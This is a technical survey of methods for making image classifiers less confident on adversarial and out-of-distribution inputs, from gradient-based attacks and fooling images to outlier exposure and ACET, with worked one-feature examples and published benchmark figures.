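# Training classifiers to be less confident on adversarial examples: methods, gains and side effects

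## Input gradients, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier, sometimes called a discriminator, is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples. For each input, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the largest of these is its confidence.

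High confidence usually goes with a right answer on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, but often doesn't on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from some other source. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. One reason is that a classifier can only choose among a fixed list of classes. A cat-dog classifier has to call an airplane a cat or a dog. It may do so confidently if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

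Since 2014, researchers have worked on one remedy, which is to find such inputs using the classifier's own gradients, add them to the training data, and train the classifier to be uncertain about them. The remedy uses a few standard techniques, and a model with a single input feature is enough to show how they work together.

### Softmax, loss and the decision boundary

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

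pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. With two classes, a logit lead of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as one reason networks rarely output near-equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs.

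Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong an output is. For an input with the correct class y, the loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5 and about 4 when p_y is 0.02. The label can also be a set of target probabilities q₁, …, q_K, in which case the loss is −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K). This general form makes it possible to train a network to be uncertain.

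The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two most probable classes are tied. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a partition of the input space into regions that meet at the boundary. For an image network, the boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions, and nobody can write down an equation for it.

With one feature it is a single point. Let the input be a number x, and let the logits of class 1 and class 2 be 2x and 0. Softmax then gives

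p₁ = exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + 1) = sigmoid(2x)

and the boundary lies at x = 0, with class 1 to the right and class 2 to the left. Take a training point x = 1 that belongs to class 1. The model gives it a class-1 probability of 0.88, at a loss of 0.13.

### Gradients on the input

A network learns by back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, starting from the loss, to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

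Backpropagation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every input feature, such as each pixel of an image, as well as every weight. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe holding the weights fixed and optimising over the input instead.

In the one-feature model with weight w, the loss for class 1 is log(1 + exp(−wx)). At w = 2 and x = 1, its derivative is −x(1 − p₁) = −0.12 with respect to the weight and −w(1 − p₁) = −0.24 with respect to the input. Training therefore increases the weight to lower the loss. With the weight fixed, decreasing x raises the loss and moves the input towards the decision boundary.

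Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇ₓ L for the gradient of the loss on the input, and ε for the size of the step. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered along the classifier's gradient to change its prediction or its confidence. Applied to the training point at x = 1 with three step sizes, the formula gives:

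| Step ε | New x | Class-1 probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | class 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | class 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 3 | −2 | 0.02 | class 2, at 98% confidence |

A step of 0.1 is harmless here with one feature, but with many features the small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear model has n features with weights of average magnitude m, a step of ε shifts its output by ε·m·n. With a hundred features of weight 2, a step of 0.1 shifts the logit by 20, far more than is needed to flip any answer in the table. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A step of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

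The point in the last row is far beyond the boundary, and the model is more confident about it than about its training point because the magnitude of the logit 2x grows linearly without limit. Goodfellow and colleagues note that linear models in general make more extreme predictions farther from the data, and a later theorem extends this to many deep networks.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole length of the step. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a better search takes many small steps and recomputes it each time. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), here in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

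xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set, which usually contains all inputs whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. With α = 0.3 and ε = 1, the training point moves from 1 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The next step would take it to −0.2, which is outside the limit, so Π returns it to 0.

One FGSM step of size 1 reaches the same place, because FGSM is exact for this kind of model. For deep networks the two differ a good deal. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their hardened networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM but only 45.8% against 20-step PGD. A defence may therefore look good against one-step attacks only because those attacks search poorly.

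In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use the gradient to change each test image slightly in a way that *raises* the network's confidence. Confidence tends to rise more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones, which helps to tell them apart.

### Adversarial training

Standard adversarial training puts the altered inputs back into the training data with their original labels. The lecture notes describe it as a loop: draw a batch of labelled examples, find for each the change within the limit that raises the current loss most, then update the weights on the changed examples as if they were ordinary data. The search starts afresh at every round, because the weights have moved in the meantime. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

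max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all allowed changes δ.

Some versions of adversarial training also use the clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss equally between the original examples and their FGSM versions. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Retraining did much less for confidence. When the retrained network still got an adversarial example wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%. This is unsurprising because the procedure trains the network to be *more* confident in the original class throughout the neighbourhood of each example, and nothing in the loss rewards lower confidence. On harder image sets, the procedure also lowers accuracy on unaltered images (87.3% against 95.2% in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks). *Adversarial Unlearning* (2022) instead uses a step ten times larger and a loss that lowers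 confidence at the new point.

### Which label for the point at −2?

Whether that reversal makes sense depends on what the new point is. In the earlier example, a step of 3 moved the training point to x = −2, where the model is 98% confident in class 2. If we add this new point to the training set, there are three ways to label it.

If the point keeps its original label, class 1, the model has to raise p₁ from 0.02 towards 1, which means moving the boundary from 0 to somewhere left of −2. Keeping the label is plainly right for a step of 0.1 but strange for a step of 3, because that step is larger than the distance between the classes.

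Adding a "none of these" class lets the model classify the point as foreign. This requires a third output that is the largest around −2 but not at 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call an extra output the traditional solution for nonsense inputs. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that it forces all foreign inputs into one region of the network's internal representation, even when they have little in common. They trained a digit classifier with Latin letters as the extra class, then tested it on Devanagari characters. Most fell in the extra class's region, but many overlapped with the digits, some at high probability.

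Li and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs. Their network's known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of the extra class were cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An extra class seems to work mainly on inputs that resemble its examples.

The uniform target gives every class the same probability, here 0.5 and 0.5, and needs no new output. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the loss for this target is lowest exactly when all class probabilities are equal, so to minimize it the model must give both classes equal probability at −2. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) applies the same target to a large set of real outlier images instead of gradient-made ones. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the training data plus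 a constant times the cross-entropy to the uniform target on the outliers.

Now suppose that real class-2 data lie at −2 as well. In the one-feature model one would expect exactly that, since the left side is where class 2 lives. The same input then carries two incompatible labels, and no output satisfies both. Cross-entropy settles such a conflict by averaging: the best possible output at a point is the mean of the targets there. For the uniform target, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the result as

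p(k | x) = r · c(k | x) + (1 − r)/K

where r is the share of real data among the training examples at x, and c(k | x) is the true probability of class k among those real data. If half of the examples at −2 are real members of class 2 and half are altered points, the labels lead to these outputs:

| Label of the altered points | Class 1 | Class 2 | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
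| Extra class | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform target | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |

The uniform target does the least damage to the prediction. The classifier still predicts class 2 as long as any real class-2 data lie there, whereas with either of the other labels it stops doing so once the altered points are in the majority. But its confidence in class 2 falls from near certainty to 75%, and would fall to 55% with ten classes instead of two. A system that rejects low-confidence inputs will start to reject real members of class 2.

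These figures assume a model flexible enough to produce any output at any point, which the one-feature model is not. Suppose its only training data were x = 1 with label class 1 and x = −2 with the uniform target, equally weighted. The best value of its single weight would be about 0.42 instead of 2. This would lower the class-1 probability at x = 1 from 0.88 to 0.60, although lower confidence was not wanted there, and the probability at x = −2 would still be 0.30 instead of 0.5.

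The one-dimensional example also exaggerates the conflict because the only way out of class 1 leads straight into class 2. A photograph can change in thousands of directions, and a long step along the gradient can end where no real picture of any class lies. Low confidence does no harm there, at least in principle. The length and direction of the step therefore matter at least as much as the label, and possibly more, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an extra class, uniform targets and a separate in-or-out detector performed similarly when trained in exactly the same way.

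### Two goals called OOD robustness

The phrase "OOD robustness" covers two different aims, and a method can advance one while it harms the other.

One aim is to detect inputs that belong to no known class, such as the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier. Researchers call this change semantic shift and the task OOD detection. None of the classes is correct, so the best the system can do is flag the input. The other aim is to stay accurate on known classes under changed conditions, such as different lighting, a blurred lens, or drawings instead of photographs. This change is called covariate shift, and the input still has a correct class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, reports that "OOD robustness" and "OOD generalization" are common names for this second aim, and says that a blurry dog should still be classified as a dog. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux,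 Franchi and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts such images as in-distribution when testing detectors.

The one-feature model can illustrate both kinds of input. A member of an unknown third class might fall at x = 5, where the model assigns class 1 a probability above 99.99%, so a detector that relies on confidence would miss it. If the sensor instead drifted so that every reading came out 0.8 too low, the class-1 point would read 0.2. The model would still classify it correctly, but with only 60% confidence, and a detector that rejects everything under 70% would discard it.

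Low confidence is useful at 5 but unwanted at 0.2. Li and colleagues call the two aims "fundamentally different goals". They add that engineers design image networks so that their outputs don't change under shifts of the second kind, which makes those outputs an odd choice for detecting such shifts. They also found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks but lowered accuracy under changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of shift at once and report that all current approaches struggled.

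### AUROC and FPR95

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence, with lower confidence indicating a more unfamiliar input. Two numbers summarise how well the score separates in-distribution inputs from outliers, which are test inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier is scored as more foreign than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower values are better.

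A hypothetical test set has twenty in-distribution images and four outliers. Seventeen of the in-distribution images have a confidence of 0.99, and the other three have 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. The outliers have 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, which are lower than the confidence of 17, 18, 19 and 20 in-distribution images respectively. The outlier has the lower confidence in 74 of the 80 possible pairs of an outlier and an in-distribution image, so AUROC is 0.925. Accepting 95% of the in-distribution images, or nineteen of the twenty, requires a threshold no higher than 0.70. At 0.70, two of the four outliers are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%.

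A detector can thus rank nearly everything correctly and still let half of the outliers through. A high AUROC can also accompany a high FPR95 on real data. When Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against crops from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, plain confidence reached an AUROC of 0.953 with an FPR95 of 34.7%. Their method raised the AUROC to 0.991, which looks like a small gain, but cut the FPR95 to 4.3%.

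Papers differ on which class FPR95 treats as positive. Liang and colleagues use the definition above, as does *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and count false alarms among in-distribution inputs. In the small example, their threshold catches all four outliers but flags three of the twenty in-distribution inputs, so the same detector scores 15% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

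Neither number helps if the score measures the wrong thing. In the one-feature model, an ordinary, ambiguous input at x = 0 gets 0.5 for each class, and so does a foreign input on which uniform targets have worked perfectly, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Li and colleagues found the same overlap in networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Many of its pictures show several objects, and the networks are rightly unsure which one to name. Confidence and similar scores separated those pictures from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

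## 2014–2018: fooling images as an extra class, then uniform labels on generated samples

The first retraining experiments used fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images for LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet.

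They generated the images with an evolutionary algorithm instead of computing them from gradients. The algorithm alters images at random and keeps, for each class, the image that the network has given the highest probability so far. For the retraining experiments, they encoded each image as a small function that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetric and repeating patterns. After 200 generations, the digit network's median confidence in these images was 99.99%. The ImageNet network's median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as its median on real photographs it classifies correctly (86.7%).

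### Fifteen rounds of retraining

Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged data, and then ran evolution again against the new network. The last step matters because a network can learn to reject the old fooling images and still be fooled by new ones.

On MNIST they added 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 more in every later round, up to a fifteenth network. A selection of the networks shows how little it helped:

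| Network | Fooling images in training | Median confidence in new fooling images | Error on real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% | 1.01% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% | 0.95% |

The network's confidence on fooling images fell twice during retraining but recovered each time. By the last round, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet the evolutionary search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with near certainty. The retraining did not reduce accuracy.

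On ImageNet, a single round of training with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence on such images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on the original photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class had to contain about seven times as many images as an ordinary class for this to work, but a similar surplus did not help the digit network.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. They tested what the retrained ImageNet network had learned on 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people breed pictures in the same encoding by picking the ones they like. Many of these pictures are recognisable, and none were in the training data, but the network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had therefore learned to spot a style of image. This explains why evolution in that style had trouble fooling it, but is little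 evidence of how it would handle fooling images made in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by following the gradient from a nearly blank image until the original network was 99.99% confident, but they retrained only on the evolved ones. They also ran only one round of retraining on ImageNet, and the MNIST experiment would have looked like a partial success too if judged by its fourth network alone.

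*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) changes the output layer rather than the training data. It gives each class several outputs, trains them all towards the same value, and multiplies them at test time. The product is high only where the outputs agree, which tends to be near the training data. The method reduced fooling on MNIST without training on fooling images.

### Noise, and one step away from noise

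Goodfellow and colleagues called evolutionary search "overkill" for finding fooling images, except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. To make a network predict a particular class, they added one gradient step to the noise, in the direction that raises that class's probability. On a CIFAR-10 network, this worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

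They then trained a network on the noise. Its error rate on fresh noise dropped to zero, and it classified real digits as well as before. But a noise image altered by one FGSM step still fooled it.

The effects of random pixel values on any one logit mostly cancel, whereas the small changes of a gradient step add up. Random sampling almost never produces an image with pixels aligned in this way, even with many samples, so training on random samples doesn't correct the network on such images. ACET (2018) later trained on the images that the gradient search finds, rather than on the random images where the search starts.

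Training on noise also did not significantly lower the error rate on real digits, whereas adversarial training with the original labels had lowered it from 0.94% to 0.84% on a network of the same kind. Noise was easy to generate and did no harm as training data, but the network learned little from it beyond how to handle noise.

### Detectors with a class for attacks

In 2017 several groups tried the extra class on ordinary adversarial examples, which still look like the original image to a person. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that such inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, so a classifier should be able to learn them as a separate class. They tested this on digits, Android malware and medical data. On two of the three datasets, the network assigned over 80% of adversarial examples to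 the new class. On the other, it caught few, but an attacker had to make changes 150% larger to mislead it.

These tests used attacks that ignored the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the scheme on MNIST, along with a similar one that uses a separate detector network. Both caught about 98% of the adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence. It succeeded every time against both schemes, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than without any defence. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were weak even against attacks that ignored them, catching 70% of the attacks only when they also flagged 40% of the ordinary images.

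The defence fails for much the same reason as the MNIST retraining did. An attacker can compute gradients for the extra class as for any other output, so a new search can lower that output while raising another. Grosse and colleagues added a note to their paper conceding that stronger attacks defeat the method. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that the tests covered only small models with few classes, and that the detector needs examples of an attack before it can learn to recognise it.

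### Uniform targets and a generator

Already in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had written that a classifier without an extra output should ideally give nearly equal probabilities to nonsense inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, turned this wish into a loss. Their confidence loss is the average of

−log p(y | x) over the training data, plus β · KL(U ‖ p(· | x′)) over a set of outliers x′.

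Here U is the uniform distribution over the K classes, β sets the weight of the second part, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K

This divergence equals the cross-entropy to the uniform target minus the constant log K, so both have the same gradient. The divergence is 0 when all probabilities are equal and about 1.3 at x = −2 in the one-feature model, where the two classes get 2% and 98%.

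Training with this loss requires outliers, and the space of possible outliers is far too large to cover. Lee and colleagues proposed taking them from close to the data, and illustrated the idea in two dimensions, with two classes that form clusters in a square from −50 to 50. A network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square remained overconfident in regions near the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square around the clusters, from −20 to 20, they were about six times as dense, and the network was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else in the larger square. Lee and colleagues hoped that low confidence around the edge of the data would spread outwards by itself.

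For images, nobody can draw a square around the data, so Lee and colleagues trained a network to produce the samples. They adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. A generator G turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator D, separate from the classifier, estimates the probability that an image is real. In their version, the generator minimises the average of

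β · KL(U ‖ p(· | G(z))) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first term is low when the classifier has low confidence, so it is high for a typical picture of a known class. The second is low when the discriminator rates the image as real, so it is high for an image far from all real pictures. The best compromise should lie at the edge of the data, where images still look fairly real but don't clearly belong to any class. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which is trained on real images with their labels and generated images with uniform targets.

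Lee and colleagues compared these samples with a ready-made set of outliers, the house-number photographs in the SVHN dataset. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted, and LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Training | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, Tiny ImageNet | FPR95, LSUN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 80.1% |
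| Uniform targets on SVHN | 0.2% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 80.6% |
| Uniform targets on generated images | 74.6% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 81.4% |

Training on house numbers as outliers made the CIFAR-10 classifier nearly perfect at rejecting house numbers but slightly worse at rejecting other outliers. Training on the generated images instead improved rejection on all three sets without reducing accuracy, though the classifier still accepted most outliers. Training on real outliers worked far better when the datasets were swapped. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers rejected practically every outlier from all the sets tested, including noise.

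These figures are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings separately for each test set, using 1,000 images from that set. Nobody could do this for outliers that are unknown in advance.

Lee and colleagues also compared the uniform target with an extra class, using SVHN photographs as training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Both methods rejected over 99% of the SVHN photographs. The network with the extra class accepted essentially all unseen outlier photographs, while the one with the uniform target accepted about 90%. They attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers, which fits the pattern in Nguyen's experiments. However, the comparison is weak evidence for the uniform target, because ordinary training did better than either method on the unseen photographs.

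### Samples at the edge or samples that fool

Oddly, Lee's generator favours images on which the classifier is already unsure, where training towards a uniform target has the least effect. The derivative of the uniform-target loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K, which is zero when all probabilities are equal. At x = −2 in the one-feature model, by contrast, the derivative for class 2 is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, which pushes the classifier strongly towards lower confidence.

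Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's objective. Their generator maximises essentially the same two terms that Lee's minimises, so it learns to produce images that the discriminator can distinguish from real ones and that the classifier labels confidently. They then train the classifier to predict a uniform distribution on these images. The method is close to Nguyen's, except that it searches for fooling images again after every update instead of in fifteen separate rounds, and uses a uniform target instead of an extra class.

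They trained both kinds of generator on handwritten characters. Lee's generator produced what looked like complete characters, while theirs produced well-formed fragments. When they tested the classifiers on pictures of clothing, their classifier clearly beat Lee's and came close to one trained on the clothing pictures themselves. On CIFAR-10, with three sets of photographs as outliers, their method improved AUROC over Lee's by about 12% on average. The comparison is small, and it doesn't include a new search for fooling images against the finished classifier, the test that the digit networks of 2014 failed.

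*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) raises a more basic objection to edge samples, based on what happens far from the data. It starts from a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Some regions stretch to infinity. If we move outwards in one of them, the logit with the steepest slope eventually exceeds the others by an ever-growing margin, and the confidence in its class approaches 100%, unless there is an exact tie for the steepest slope.

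Uniform targets at the edge make the logits equal there, but they do not force their slopes to be equal. Suppose there are two classes, and training has reduced one logit's lead over the other to zero at distance 3 from the centre of the data, but the lead still grows by 0.1 per unit of distance beyond that. At distance 50 the lead is 4.7, and the network is 99% confident again. Equal logits throughout every outer region would prevent this, but the loss does not require them.

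Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Vernekar and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in a bounded space, using two clusters in a plane, the same square from −50 to 50, and a network like Lee's. With outliers placed close to the clusters, uniform targets left the network highly confident at many points farther out. With an extra class, the network classified the distant points correctly. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, showed a milder version of the same problem. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both labels worked and neither was clearly better.

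This seems to contradict Lee's two-dimensional picture, in which low confidence did spread outwards. The difference may be due to where the outliers were placed, since Lee's filled a sizeable box around the clusters while Vernekar's stayed near the clusters' edges. In either case, the spreading depends on the slopes the classifier happens to learn, so it cannot be relied on.

An extra class might help because its logit could grow fastest in every region far from the training data, so the network would become more confident that distant inputs are out-of-distribution. Vernekar and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee this. They also suggest that Lee's extra class did badly because the generated samples covered the edge of the training data poorly, but that explanation doesn't fit because Lee's comparison used real photographs of house numbers.

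Their criticism of the generator was better supported. Lee and colleagues had shown in two dimensions that its samples surround the data, but the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers from a box around the clusters, which in effect showed it where the edge was. Without that earlier training, and despite much tuning, the generator covered only part of the edge and its samples lacked variety. A generator that cannot surround two clusters in a plane is unlikely to surround the photographs of CIFAR-10.

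The same group then generated samples differently in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019). They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and used it to find the directions in which real images vary. They made some outliers by moving training images at right angles to all those directions, which mostly changed the background, and others by decoding unusual combinations of the compressed numbers, which distorted the object. They assigned all the outliers to an extra class.

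On MNIST this worked much better than Lee's method. With handwritten letters as test outliers, its FPR95 was 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for Lee's, and accuracy on digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. But the two methods differ in both the samples and the label, so it is unclear which difference caused the improvement. And Nguyen's experiments had shown that MNIST digits can behave quite differently from photographs.

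### Outlier exposure

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generator with real images. For their main experiments, they drew these from a collection of 80 million small web images and removed any that also appear in the CIFAR sets. They then fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes through the training data. They used the same settings for all test outliers, none of which the classifier had seen.

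The AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over eight kinds of test outliers, rose from 0.893 to 0.978. Its FPR95, here the share of false alarms among in-distribution images, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The method also worked on text, with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

The test of Lee's generator followed the same rules, using the published code at its default settings and one model for all test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the generator raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real images lowered that rate to 11.8%. Better settings might have improved the generator's results, but choosing them would have required knowing the outliers in advance.

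Training on synthetic outliers, made by adding noise to training images, did not help the classifier detect new outliers, because it soon memorised the noise pattern. The variety of the outlier images mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as using all of them, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

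The results also bear on the dispute about edge samples. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, it got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting plain noise, so difficult examples close to the data are not enough on their own. An extra class again did less well than the uniform target, although Vernekar's argument doesn't favor either when the outliers are this varied.

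Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%, although later studies found drawbacks in other settings. The method was weaker against outliers that resemble the known classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, the false alarm rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scenes tested on 69 other kinds, the rate rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%.

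## 2018–2019: lowering confidence around noise images (ACET)

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the theorem behind Vernekar's objection to edge samples and proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). ACET starts from noise images, follows the classifier's gradient to nearby images with high confidence, and lowers the confidence there. Their theorem makes it very unlikely that such training lowers confidence everywhere it should, so the practical question is how far its effect reaches.

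### Why scaling an input raises confidence

The theorem shows that a ReLU network's confidence at αx approaches 1 as the scaling factor α grows, for almost every input x. It requires only that no two logits have the same gradient within a linear region.

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given input. With N units there are at most 2ᴺ combinations, and for any fixed combination every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share a combination form a region with flat sides. Such a region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
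2. The points αx lie on a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a convex region it cannot return, because the region would then also contain the stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is its slope along the ray and aₖ is a constant. If class m has the steepest slope, its probability is

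p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(s_m − sₖ) + aₖ − a_m)), with the sum over all other classes k.

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to 0 as α grows, so p_m approaches 1. The theorem is stated for "almost every" case because two logits can tie for the steepest slope, but only in directions that together have zero volume.

Confidence can fall before it rises as α grows. Suppose the logits of three classes in the last region are 0.5α + 3, 0.6α + 1 and 0.2α + 8. At α = 10, the network predicts class 3 with 84% confidence. At α = 20, the three logits are nearly equal and confidence drops to 42%. At α = 100, the network predicts class 2 with 99.97% confidence.

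A common way to soften a network's probabilities is to divide all logits by a constant. This makes the slopes smaller but not equal, so it only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network with identical slopes unless its output is constant, and they left open how training could enforce this.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points x₁, …, x_N:

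fₖ(x) = Σ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all training points every bump is close to 0, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. All probabilities are within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

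r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class probability is between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. Raising A to 10,000 increases that distance only to 3.4. A classifier can therefore have low confidence far from the data, and the problem comes from ReLU networks.

### What the theorem leaves open for images

Pixel values are bounded, so multiplying an image by a large α pushes them outside the valid range. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether any valid image gets high confidence.

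Experiments on real images show a tendency in the other direction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' predictions on eight datasets with the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, this is the uniform distribution. The networks' predictions tended to be closer to this baseline when the test inputs were easier to tell apart from the training data.

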